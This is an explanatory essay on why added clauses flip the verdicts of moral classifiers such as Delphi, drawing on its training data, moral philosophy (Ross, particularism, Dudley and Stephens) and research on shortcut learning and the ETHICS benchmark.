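# Why added context changes the verdicts of moral classifiers

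## How a moral classifier works, and what the clause about hunger did

A moral classifier is a language model that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict on whether the act is acceptable. Some research groups train a model for this one job, while others ask a general chat model. The best-known purpose-built classifier is Delphi, built by a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. On 14 October 2021 the group opened Ask Delphi, a public web page where anyone could type in a phrase and read the model's reply. Later that month, The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that Delphi rated eating babies "okay" as long as the eater was "really, really hungry".

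A person who read the phrase would see at once that hunger, though a good reason to eat many things, is no reason to eat this one. The model's verdict did not reflect that, partly because of how such a model processes a phrase.

### From phrase to verdict

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes two main ways of using Delphi. In free-form mode, the user types a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call", as a phrase or a question. The model returns a class and a short judgement like "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". The class is positive, negative or "discretionary", which covers acts that people leave to individual choice. In yes/no mode, the user types a statement that already contains a moral judgement, and the model agrees or disagrees with it. For example, it should answer "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". The demo at first also had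 a mode that compared two acts.

Delphi sorts actions into positive, discretionary and negative classes, but Jiang and colleagues usually merge the first two when they score it, because the line between them is blurry. Delphi labels eating apples discretionary, for example, though positive would also be reasonable. Delphi matched the crowd's label for 80.4% of held-out free-form items with three classes, and for 93.5% with the first two merged. (The group's headline figure of 92.8% comes from a different measurement, in which crowdworkers rated whether the written replies were plausible.) A flip is a change of verdict from wrong to acceptable or the reverse, so a change from "it's good" to "it's okay" does not count.

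Delphi's training had three stages. Google first trained T5, a model that treats every task as turning one string of text into another, on a large body of text. Delphi used the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Researchers then tuned T5 on six sets of common-sense questions, on topics such as how physical objects behave and how people react to one another, and named the result UNICORN. In the third stage, the Delphi group built on UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on common-sense knowledge. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, peer-reviewed, 2025) gives the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing what a live wire does. But the common-sense stage turned out to matter little. A version of Delphi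 that skipped it scored 93.3% on the two-sided test, compared with 93.5% for the version that included it.

In the last stage, the group trained the model to give moral verdicts. They collected 1.7 million judgements into a dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, and ran 400,000 rounds of training on it, which took about three days. Each round compared the model's output on 16 examples with the stored answers, then adjusted the parameters to make those answers slightly more probable.

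The model takes in the whole phrase, including the clause about hunger, as one string and produces a reply that training has made probable for similar strings. This procedure doesn't require it to list the reasons for and against an act and weigh them. Something like weighing might still arise inside the network if it helped predict crowdworkers' answers, but the training target is the answer itself, regardless of how the network reaches it.

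### What the Norm Bank contains

The Norm Bank holds 1,670,620 items. The group took almost all of the underlying material from existing datasets in which crowdworkers had already supplied the judgements. By far the largest source is Social Chemistry, which takes everyday situations from two Reddit forums ("Am I the Asshole?" and "Confessions"), the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of short stories. Crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb about those situations, each with a judgement ("it's rude") and an action ("running the blender at 5am"). Social Chemistry accounts for 971,620 of the free-form items, and its rules of thumb also yielded the 477,514 yes/no statements. Together these make up about 87% of the Norm Bank. The group produced many of the yes/no statements by reversing a rule automatically, so that the model would be trained on "it is rude to protect the feelings of others"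 with the correct reply, "no, it is kind".

Moral Stories contributes 144,000 items from short narratives in which a character follows or breaks a norm. Social Bias Frames contributes 28,242 items built from online posts. The group reworded these posts as acts of saying or posting something, to teach the model that bigoted remarks are bad. ETHICS contributes 20,948 items based on scenarios of one or two sentences, which its makers selected to avoid divisive dilemmas. The small remainder consists of comparisons between two acts.

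The people who supplied these labels were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, according to the 2025 paper. A Delphi verdict is a prediction of what such people would say about a phrase. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that the model is descriptive in this sense and that they do not vouch for the judgements it has learned.

Many Norm Bank phrases contain a clause built like the one about hunger. The group wanted the model to handle acts in context, so they wrote templates that use "when", "if" or "given that" to join an act to a situation, or to a situation and an intention. In one of the Moral Stories, the bare act is "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags". One template uses "given that" to add the situation, in which Mike has failed a big test and feels frustrated. A longer one adds the situation with "when", then his intention to work off the frustration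 physically. Each of these three versions also has a question form, which asks whether the act is "ok" and puts any context after "when" or "if". So one act becomes six inputs, all with the answer "It's fine."

That sameness arises because the group gave each Moral Stories act and its versions in context a single label, good or bad. These templates expose the model to many clauses, but the clause never changes the verdict within a set of six. Examples in which context does change the verdict had to come from other items in the collection whose original wording already included a condition. One rule of thumb from Social Chemistry, "change plans if there's a good reason", is labelled "It's okay".

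Clauses in the training data did help. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller T5 model only on items with no preposition, conjunction or similar marker of added context, about 7% of the total, and another copy on a random 1% of the full mixture. The second copy did better on held-out items, by 89.7% to 87.1%, although it was trained on a seventh as many examples.

### The flips that users reported

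Once the page was public, people found that adding certain clauses could make Delphi approve of nearly anything it had condemned. The Verge reported that "if it makes everyone happy" worked for any immoral act, including genocide. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) described a milder case, in which Delphi approved of playing a loud song at 3am beside a roommate with an early shift "as long as it makes you happy". On the blog AI Weirdness, adding "if I really want to" excused all sorts of crimes, including murder. In the same blog's examples about theft, Delphi classed "stealing a giraffe from the zoo" as wrong, but as okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe" and also "if the sign says it's a giraffe", which gives no reason for stealing it.

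Adding "without apologizing" had the opposite effect and turned harmless acts into rude ones. The Verge's examples were standing still and making pancakes, and AI Weirdness got the same result for looking at three plush giraffes. The blog's guess is that anyone who mentions the lack of an apology presumably thinks one was due. This is plausible as an account of how people talk, and it makes the change in verdict a little less silly than it looks, since a human reader might also suspect that something had gone wrong.

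Some verdicts flipped with hardly any new information. The Verge found that Delphi labeled "having an abortion" "okay" but "aborting a baby" "murder", and its reporter suspected that the second wording is more inflammatory and goes with anti-abortion sentiment. In the same article, Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but allowed "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". The second phrase describes the drinking more gently and also adds a claim that nobody gets hurt, so the pair doesn't show which change flipped the verdict.

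All of this is limited as evidence because people chose which outputs to share. Every reply on the demo came with a link for posting it to Twitter, and people are more likely to share a funny failure than a sensible answer. Jiang and colleagues put the traffic at over four million queries, but none of the articles gives the number of failures among them or the number of phrases its writer tried. If one query in a thousand had produced something absurd, four million queries would have produced four thousand absurd answers, enough for a week of viral posts. The screenshots in circulation might have looked much the same if the rate had been one in three.

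The most famous example is also incomplete, because The Verge did not print Delphi's reply to "eating babies" on its own. The claim that hunger reversed the verdict therefore depends on the fairly safe assumption that Delphi condemned the phrase without it.

Downes (2021), in *Ask Delphi*, a short note on his education blog three days after the launch, found Delphi's replies "generally good", with some poor ones on trickier questions. The Verge itself thought that most people would accept many of Delphi's responses to small changes of detail, such as its verdicts that ignoring an urgent call was rude but ignoring a call when you cannot speak was okay. Delphi also scored 88.7% on a set of contextual items that its developers wrote. But the developers do not dispute that failures of the hunger type occur. Their 2025 paper gives "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual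 query that Delphi gets wrong and people rarely would. Added context did flip Delphi's verdicts in this way, but how often is unknown.

Repeating the October 2021 queries on the same page would not settle the matter, because the demo has since changed. The site dropped its comparison tool early on and added disclaimers, including one that the model only guesses what an average American might think. Liwei Jiang told Futurism that Delphi was a research prototype "not built to give people advice". The group later switched the page to a retrained version, Delphi+. The Allen Institute for AI's *Featured Demos* still listed a machine-ethics prototype in May 2024, but the maintainers of *delphi-ai*, an unofficial software package that connects other programs to the demo, warn that the service could go offline at any time. It is uncertain whether it still answers queries in October 2026. It would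 be better to run the released model. The group has published its code and trained models on GitHub and gives the Norm Bank to researchers who fill in a request form, so anyone with the hardware for an 11-billion-parameter model can test the giraffe and the hunger clause again. The released model may differ from the one the public queried in the demo's first week.

### Four kinds of addition

Whether the context should have flipped the verdict depends on what the added words contribute. Four kinds of addition need separate names.

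A *justifying clause* gives a good enough reason to change the verdict. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated "killing a bear" as wrong and "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, as most people would. Despite its name, a justifying clause can also change the verdict from acceptable to wrong. For example, "helping a friend" is good, but "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad.

An *outweighed clause* gives a real reason for an act, but one too weak to change the verdict when the act is grave. Examples are hunger in the case of the babies and job creation in the case of genocide. Delphi did not fail on every such clause. It still judged "killing a bear to please a child" to be wrong, although pleasing a child generally counts in an act's favour.

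An *irrelevant clause* has no moral bearing on the act at all. The sign that says "giraffe" is the cleanest example from 2021.

A *rewording* changes the words or format of a description but not the situation it describes. The Delphi group expected rewordings to cause trouble and added variants such as "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza" to the training data. Of the reported flips, the one between two phrases for abortion comes closest to a rewording, but the example is contestable. Calling a fetus a baby takes a side, and someone on that side could say that the two phrases describe the act differently.

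An added clause should flip a verdict only if it justifies the act. A clause that gives an outweighed reason may reasonably soften the tone of a reply. Irrelevant clauses and rewordings should make no difference.

These labels depend on both the act and the addition. "If you are really hungry" may well justify finishing the bread that a housemate was saving, but it is outweighed when the act is eating babies. "Without apologizing" matters a good deal after stepping on someone's foot and not at all after making pancakes. A tester therefore cannot list suspicious clauses and count every flip they cause as an error. Someone has to judge each combination, and people will sometimes disagree about whether a clause justifies an act or is outweighed. The awesome giraffe example takes some thought, but it probably counts as outweighed, since wanting a thing is a reason for taking it, though a very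 poor one.

### Counting flips

The best way to isolate the effect of an addition is with a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ in only one word or clause. The giraffe phrases with and without the sign are a minimal pair. So are two phrases AI Weirdness tried, "A man not cooking dinner", which got "okay", and "A woman not cooking dinner", which got "not okay". The two drunk-driving phrases are not a minimal pair, for the reason given above.

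With a set of pairs in hand, a tester can work out the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes sides. Suppose the set has ten pairs, each made of a bare phrase and the same phrase with an addition, and suppose that two imaginary classifiers, A and B, give these results:

| Kind of addition | Pairs | Flips wanted | Flips by A | Flips by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying clause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
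| Outweighed clause | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Irrelevant clause | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewording | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both classifiers have a flip rate of 40%, but A makes no mistakes and B makes six in ten. B fails to flip its verdict for three clauses that give good reasons, and flips it for two that give bad reasons and one that gives no reason at all. The overall flip rate cannot distinguish the two classifiers. A rate of zero would not be good either, since a classifier that never flipped would get all four justifying clauses wrong.

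Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs. The rate at which this happens is the *repeat variation*. If the tester reruns B's ten bare phrases unchanged and one verdict flips, the repeat variation is 10%. B would then show about one flip in ten even without the clause, so perhaps one of its four flips was not caused by the clause.

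Suppose a model condemns a phrase with probability p on any one run. Two independent runs of that phrase disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% even when p is 0.9 and the model looks quite settled. This is the baseline for judging an added clause. If the clause changes the probability of condemnation to q, the verdicts with and without it differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p at 0.9, that is still 18% if the clause has no effect, and 50% if the clause lowers the probability of condemnation to 0.5. Someone who didn't know the baseline would overrate the clause in the second case and might see an effect in the first, where there is none. A model that always returns its most probable answer avoids this problem, because identical inputs then give identical outputs.

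The October 2021 articles report no repeat runs, only single replies, and sometimes they show only one half of a pair. They establish that such outputs occurred, but not why.

There are four views of why the verdicts flip, and each fits some examples better than others. One is that context should change moral verdicts, so a classifier that responds to added clauses has the right sort of ability but sometimes misjudges how much a clause should count. A rival view is that the model follows surface cues, words like "happy" that appear with approving labels in the training data but aren't the reason for them. A third is that the phrase is so short that it leaves out who did what and why, so there is no single right verdict for the model to get wrong. The last is that many flips may come from the wording of the question and the format of the answer, in which case we learn more from them about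 the test than about the model's grasp of right and wrong.

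## The view that context should change the verdict

A moral classifier that gave an act the same verdict in all circumstances would often be wrong. Killing is wrong, but most people would withdraw that verdict if they learned that the killer was defending himself or that the victim was a mosquito. Jiang and colleagues give both examples and argue that a good moral reasoning system should adjust to context as readily as people do. Anyone who agrees will hesitate to treat a changed verdict as a fault in itself. On this view, the clause about hunger revealed an error in how the classifier adjusts to context, which it needs to be able to do.

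### Verdicts that hold by default

A judgement is *defeasible* if it holds by default but further facts can overturn it. If we know only that a woman broke her promise, we can conclude by default that she did wrong. If we then learn that she broke it to drive an injured stranger to hospital, that conclusion no longer stands, even though she did break the promise. Further facts can't overturn a deductive conclusion in this way. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, then the bird is black, whatever else is true.

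A fact that changes a verdict can itself be overridden by another fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to moral principles are common and that exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual. Some of Delphi's published replies follow this pattern. The model rated speaking loudly in a library as rude, doing so because the library is on fire as okay, and doing so "because you lied to others that the library is on fire" as rude again. It rated mixing bleach with ammonia as dangerous, doing so for an experiment as okay, and doing so for an experiment without goggles as dangerous.

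Only some added facts can overturn a default verdict, because if every added fact could, there would be no default. The view therefore needs an account of which facts overturn a verdict and how they do it, and philosophers disagree about how.

### Reasons that count without settling the matter

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) started from conflicts between duties. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he imagines having to break a promise to relieve someone's distress. If he thinks it right to help, that is because helping is "in the circumstances more of a duty", not because it would produce more good. He argues that if keeping the promise and helping a stranger would produce equal good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. A theory that looks only at how much good an act produces cannot explain why.

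Ross called the competing considerations *prima facie* duties, or "things that tend to be our duty". He defines the term more exactly in *The Right and the Good*, where keeping a promise is a prima facie duty because the act would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind, such as leaving a person in distress. A prima facie duty still counts when it is outweighed, which is why the person who breaks the promise owes an apology.

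On this view, a clause can count in an act's favour and still be outweighed. Suppose, very crudely, that taking a loaf of bread scores 3 against, killing a child scores 1,000 against, and severe hunger scores 5 in favour. Hunger then makes taking the loaf acceptable, with a balance of 2 in favour, but leaves the killing at 995 against. Adding the hunger clause should therefore change the verdict on taking the loaf but not on the killing, even though the clause has the same weight in both cases.

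Ross gave no such numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he accepted general principles about prima facie duties but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, so someone still has to judge each conflict between duties.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, goes further. Particularists deny that moral thought depends on a supply of principles. Dancy's argument, quoted in the PhilPapers overview *Moral particularism*, is that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason on the other side. In the crude tally, the numbers would then change from case to case, so hunger would have no fixed weight.

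Delphi's replies about ignoring phone calls happen to illustrate the idea well:

| Whose call you ignore | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's | okay | rude |
| Your boss's | wrong | okay |

The fact that it is working hours counts in favour of ignoring the friend and against ignoring the boss. But a defender of general principles can fairly reply that the same reason applies in the same way in both rows, namely that an employee owes attention to the job during working hours. The hour seems to have opposite effects only because it stands in for this obligation.

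Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position called weak particularism, on which some considerations count differently from case to case while others always count the same way. The hour of a phone call might be of the first kind and the death of an innocent person of the second. Weak particularists cannot defend their view by claiming that all reasons depend on context, because they hold that some do not.

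The dispute matters less for counting flips than for how a classifier could reach its verdicts reliably. In the case of "killing a bear to please a child", Ross could say that the child's pleasure counts a little but the bear's death outweighs it, while Dancy could say that pleasure in a pointless killing counts for nothing or makes the killing worse. Both would leave the verdict at "wrong". If reasons had fixed weights, a model could give "to please a child" the same small positive weight wherever the phrase occurred. If Dancy is right, that would fail, and the model would have to interpret each clause together with the act.

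### When hunger counts

Hunger counts in favour of taking food, but English lawyers once disagreed about whether it excused even the theft of food. Francis Bacon held that a man who steals food to satisfy his present hunger commits no larceny. Matthew Hale disagreed, holding that in England a person who secretly stole for want of food or clothes committed a felony punishable by death. Both opinions appear in the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), where the judges had to decide whether extreme hunger could be a defence to murder.

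Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and seventeen-year-old Richard Parker escaped from the yacht *Mignonette* in an open boat after a storm. They had no water and, according to the case summary *Regina v Dudley and Stephens*, only two tins of turnips to eat. On the twentieth day Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, the weakest of the four. Brooks refused to take part in the killing, but he ate the body with the other two.

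The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. According to *Dudley Stephens excerpts*, it also found that there was no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing someone, but no greater need to kill the boy than to kill any of the others. The jurors left the judges to decide whether this was murder.

All five judges held that it was. Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, reasoned that the law had only ever accepted one private necessity, self-defence, as a ground for killing. He relied on two cases from Hale. A man whose life is threatened by an attacker may kill him if he cannot otherwise escape. If the attacker will spare him only for killing an innocent bystander, he must refuse, even if the attacker then kills him. Either killing would save the man's life, but only the first is lawful,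 because the person killed is the attacker.

Coleridge also asked who was to judge such a necessity, since the principle would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it. Another of the judges, Grove, pointed out that if two of the men could kill the boy, then two of the three survivors could later kill the third, and the stronger of the last pair could kill the weaker. Under this principle, three people might justifiably be killed to give a fourth a chance of rescue.

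Hunger might justify a theft or only excuse it, and the two are easily confused. A *justification* shows that the act was permissible in the circumstances, while an *excuse* leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the blame. Many people would say that a starving man is justified in taking a loaf from a full warehouse if nobody goes short. If he snatches it from someone just as hungry, the act looks wrong, but his desperation may excuse him.

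Coleridge did not keep justification and excuse apart, and wrote of a killing "justified by some well-recognised excuse". He held that the sailors had neither. He acknowledged how terrible their temptation was, and admitted that judges often have to set standards they could not meet themselves. But he would not let compassion change the definition of the crime, and left mercy to the Crown, which commuted the death sentences to six months' imprisonment. Such a light sentence suggests that somebody thought the men deserved little blame, even though the law called the killing murder.

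Some people would disagree with the court. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog recounts Dudley's explanation that all four would otherwise have died, and says that courts today would almost certainly be more lenient. Someone who counts only the lives saved could call the killing justified. Coleridge conceded that law and morality are not the same, so his judgment cannot settle the moral question. But any defence of the sailors depends on details such as the twenty days adrift, the slim hope of rescue and the victim already being close to death, and "really, really hungry" supplies none of these. Whether or not the killing was justified, the clause is too weak to make eating babies acceptable.

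The distinction between justification and excuse also affects how a tester should label clauses. An excuse is morally relevant, but it affects how much the person is to blame, not whether the act was acceptable, so it should not flip the verdict. Delphi's replies do not always separate the two. The model rated speaking loudly in a library during an earthquake as "understandable", which could mean that the act was acceptable or that nobody would blame the speaker. Crowdworkers who use the word may not have decided which they mean. Some verdicts on desperate acts may therefore flip because the classifier predicts sympathy for the person and outputs it as approval of the act.

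### What the developers measured

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 items by hand to test sensitivity to context. They began with a simple situation, then added to or changed its context to make further items at different levels of complexity. Delphi got 88.7% of the items right. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 75.4% with three worked examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30.

The published margin of 16.1 points is the gap between Delphi and the weaker of those two scores. Against the stronger one, the gap is still large, at 13.3 points. If the 259 items were independent, chance in the choice of items could shift the gap by about six or seven points either way. But many items are variations on the same act, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

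The two models also made different kinds of mistake. As the context grew more complex, GPT-3 tended to keep its default verdict. Both models gave mowing the lawn at night a negative verdict, but only Delphi's became favorable when the phrase continued "if you live in the middle of nowhere". GPT-3 even rated skipping work when you are sick as "not good". People would have found fewer examples of a model like this excusing murder because of a cheerful clause, but it would have judged ordinary situations worse. This is the best argument for the view that context should change the verdict, because the easiest way to stop a classifier from flipping is to make it ignore context, which leads to mistakes like the one about missing work when sick.

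Rigidity on ordinary cases did not protect GPT-3 on extreme ones either. It rated "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child" as good.

The verdicts on bears count in Delphi's favour, since it classified killing one to save a child as acceptable, but not killing one to please a child. The two phrases differ only in the verb, so a model that approved of any act done for a child, or of any act with a stated purpose, would have got the second one wrong. Delphi's response to a clause can therefore depend on more than whether a reason is present, though one series that the group chose to print in its introduction cannot show how often this happens.

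Jiang and colleagues also compared how people's verdicts and Delphi's shifted when the group added context to simple situations. Whenever people's verdict shifted, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it shifted by the same amount. In the remaining quarter or so, Delphi's verdict moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, which is the kind of error this view predicts. For example, people might go from "bad" to "good" while Delphi went only from "bad" to "discretionary".

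The perfect score for direction is less impressive than it sounds. Direction is a natural measure for justifying clauses, which move people's verdict. But an outweighed clause should leave people's verdict on the same side. The model's verdict should stay there too, and agreement about direction doesn't show whether it does. If people thought job creation made a terrible policy very slightly less bad, a model that swung all the way to "okay" would still have moved in the right direction.

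### What training on clauses added

The developers' training comparison also supports this view, because examples with context clearly taught the model something that simple phrases did not. The smaller model scored 89.7% after training on a small mixed set of phrases, but 87.1% after training on a set of simple phrases seven times as large. With only 0.1% of the full mixture, the same model reached 86.9%, so training on about seventy times as many simple phrases improved the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

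It is harder to say what the model learned from the compound phrases. Jiang and colleagues had no good automatic way to measure how much context a phrase contains, so they sorted the phrases using marker words as a proxy. By that test, about 93% of the Norm Bank is compound, and presumably most of the held-out items are too. The mixed copy was therefore trained on the kind of phrase it was later tested on, and some of its advantage may come from that resemblance alone.

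A model trained to give moral verdicts without any marked clauses still got 87.1% of the held-out items right. Most of those items therefore don't require anything that only training with clauses would teach. Often the act alone, or a single word in the clause, is enough to indicate the verdict, so a model can score high on the Norm Bank with a rather poor grasp of how reasons relate to acts.

### Everyday acts and grave ones

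The 259 items were meant to go beyond the Norm Bank, but they have limits. The group that built the model also wrote the test, and people who know a system well may unintentionally write phrases it can handle. The published examples mostly concern everyday acts, such as ignoring calls, mowing lawns, choosing clothes for a funeral and cleaning a toilet bowl. Among the most serious are driving a friend to the airport while drunk and mixing bleach with ammonia.

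The objection to acts like these is usually weak, and almost any decent reason outweighs it. A meeting justifies ignoring a call, and a fire justifies shouting in a library. A classifier that approved any act that came with a respectable-sounding reason would do well on such items, but it would also approve of genocide committed to create jobs.

Some of the examples include bad reasons. Delphi still answered "rude" when the person being loud in a library was angry with the librarian "for no good reason", and when the noise came from a lie about a fire. But in these phrases the wording makes it clear that the reason is bad. "If it creates jobs" is harder, because creating jobs is good and is irrelevant to the verdict only because the act is so wrong. Success with the angry library user is weak evidence that a model will keep its verdict in the jobs case.

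The view makes a prediction that could count against it. If Delphi weighs reasons roughly as people do but gets some of the weights slightly wrong, most of its errors should be in close calls, such as whether a cold night justifies taking a stranger's blanket. Errors should become rarer as the act becomes more serious, because a small mistake about the value of happiness cannot make the reasons for mass murder outweigh those against it. User reports from October 2021 do not fit this prediction. Adding "if it makes everyone happy" changed Delphi's verdict on genocide as well as on lesser wrongs. These examples were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but each is too far from a close call for a slightly wrong weight to explain it.

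The bear series fits the prediction better, since pleasing a child did not excuse killing even an animal. To find out which pattern is typical, a tester could keep one clause fixed and make the act steadily worse. "If you are really hungry" could follow eating a housemate's bread, then stealing from a shop, then robbing a beggar, then killing someone for food. If a model's verdicts reflect a weighing of hunger against harm, they should change from approval to disapproval at some point in the series and not change back. The developers' 259 items instead kept the act fixed and varied the context.

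## The view that the classifier follows surface cues

Delphi may have followed only surface cues, without weighing anything. This would explain why it approved of genocide "if it makes everyone happy", which slightly wrong weights cannot explain. If phrases about happy people mostly carry approving labels, a model can learn that the word "happy" predicts approval, whatever else the phrase describes. On this view, the clause about hunger flipped the verdict because people mostly mention hunger in connection with ordinary meals, which nobody condemns.

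The same view can account for Delphi's high scores, since a single word is often enough to indicate the verdict.

### Passing a test with the wrong rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

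At least three rules fitted those training pictures. The network could have classified them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would assume that shape was the intended rule, but a network cannot infer that from the pictures.

An ordinary test doesn't show which rule a model has learned. Researchers usually split one large set of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so any coincidence in the training set also appears in the test set. A high score shows only that the rule works on more examples of the same kind, and on those examples a rule based on position works as well as one based on shape.

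Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in practical systems. Some image classifiers recognise cows on grass but not cows on a beach. One medical classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly poorly in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Larger datasets do not necessarily help, because they also contain coincidental patterns.

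Delphi's headline score of 92.8% comes from test items drawn from the Norm Bank, like the training items. A model can score well on such a test even if it fails completely on rare inputs. For example, if five of 10,000 test phrases combined a grave act with a weak excuse, a model that got only those five wrong would score 99.95%.

### A worked example

Suppose a very simple classifier gives each act a score and each clause a score, and adds them. It converts the total, s, into the probability that people would call the act acceptable, using the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the verdict is "acceptable" for anything higher. All the numbers in this table are invented:

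| Phrase | Act | Clause | Total | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating babies | −1.2 | none | −1.2 | 0.23 | wrong |
| Stealing bread | −1.2 | none | −1.2 | 0.23 | wrong |
| Eating babies if you are really hungry | −1.2 | +2.0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | acceptable |
| Stealing bread if you are really hungry | −1.2 | +2.0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | acceptable |

The classifier learned its score for the clause from harmless cases. Suppose crowdworkers approve of 50% of a set of minor acts, such as taking the last slice of pizza, when the description gives no reason, and 88% when it includes the clause that the person is really hungry. That increase corresponds to 2.0 points in the score. This is a fair estimate of how much hunger changes approval of taking the pizza, but the classifier adds the same 2.0 to the score of any act described with that clause.

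Eating babies and stealing bread can start with the same score if the labels record only whether people call an act wrong. The score then reflects how sure the classifier is that people will disapprove, not how bad the act is. The classifier may even be less sure about eating babies, because people rarely write to advice columns about it. If eating babies scored −8, adding hunger would raise the total only to −6, and the verdict would not change. But training does little to push scores that low, because once the classifier gives a wrong act a 1% chance of being acceptable, its predictions can barely improve. Delphi had somewhat more information about severity than this classifier, since the written judgements in its training data distinguish what is "rude" from what is "wrong".

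The classifier can avoid the mistake if the weight of the clause depends on the act. For example, the total could be the score for the act plus w times the score for the clause, where w is 1 for theft and 0 for killing. With the clause added, stealing bread still ends up at 0.8 and becomes acceptable, while eating babies stays at −1.2 and remains "wrong".

A network with 11 billion parameters can easily represent a rule like this, but whether it learns the rule depends on the examples. If the training data mentions hunger only alongside minor acts, then w is always 1, and the two rules make identical predictions for every training phrase. Training then cannot favour the better rule, just as training on the pictures could not favour shape over position. Only phrases that combine hunger with a grave act, labelled "wrong", would distinguish the two rules.

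### Where a permissive clause might get its weight

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the Delphi paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) complain that the data mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's reply to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but not really a moral judgement. Its reply to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" is "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule.

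This mixture could explain why clauses about a person's needs and wishes have so much influence. In matters of health and taste, needs and wishes often determine whether an act is a good idea. Whether to have a second dinner depends on how hungry you are, and "if I really want to" is a good reason for buying a hat. A model that learned from many phrases like these might give the same clause as much weight when the act is murder. In both drink examples, the condition turns a harmless act into a bad idea, so "if" is not simply a cue for approval. If Delphi does follow cues, they must include what comes after the "if".

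Talat and colleagues also question whether the Norm Bank is a good sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and whether anyone could say what a good sample would be. Nobody has a complete list of such situations to sample from. A collection built from advice columns and Reddit posts will include many everyday situations, such as disputes with roommates or over weddings, and very few involving rare acts such as cannibalism.

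### A benchmark meant to resist surface cues

Some designers of moral tests anticipated the problem. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that later supplied part of the Norm Bank. Its commonsense morality section contains short scenarios written by crowdworkers and longer ones from Reddit, all in the first person. The model has to predict whether the narrator describes doing something they clearly should not have done.

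The group wanted only clear-cut cases. Five workers relabelled each short scenario, and the group kept it if at least four agreed. It also told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The benchmark therefore mostly tests default verdicts, and a high score is weak evidence that a classifier can handle unusual exceptions.

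To guard against surface cues, the group asked each writer for two similarly worded scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. A classifier cannot use a word that appears in both scenarios to tell them apart. Tests built this way are called *contrast sets*. Their makers change existing items slightly and work out the correct label for each new version.

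The other precaution was to filter out easy items. The group trained two small language models on 80% of the examples, tested them on the rest, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples that were hardest for the small models went into a separate "Hard Test".

On the normal commonsense test, where guessing would score 50%, a model that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order scored 62.9%. Word choice alone therefore provides some information about the verdict, but not much. BERT-base, a language model that takes word order into account, scored 86.5% after training on ETHICS. On the Hard Test, the two models' scores fell to 44.0% and 48.7%, respectively.

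The way the hard items were selected explains at least part of BERT's drop, so the drop does not prove that BERT had relied on cues. The group chose hard items based on the errors of compact versions of BERT and its successor, RoBERTa. BERT is likely to get an item wrong if a compact version of it does. GPT-3, which the group did not use for filtering, fell only from 73.3% to 66.0%. Some of the easy items that the filter removed may also have been easy simply because the act was obviously wrong.

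The individual errors are more informative. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that the narrator was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to have her ovaries sterilized "to improve the gene pool". When the group changed the name to "Ruth", the probability fell to 46%, which reversed the verdict. The name has no bearing on whether the advice was wrong. But the model was close to undecided in both cases, so even a small effect could change the verdict.

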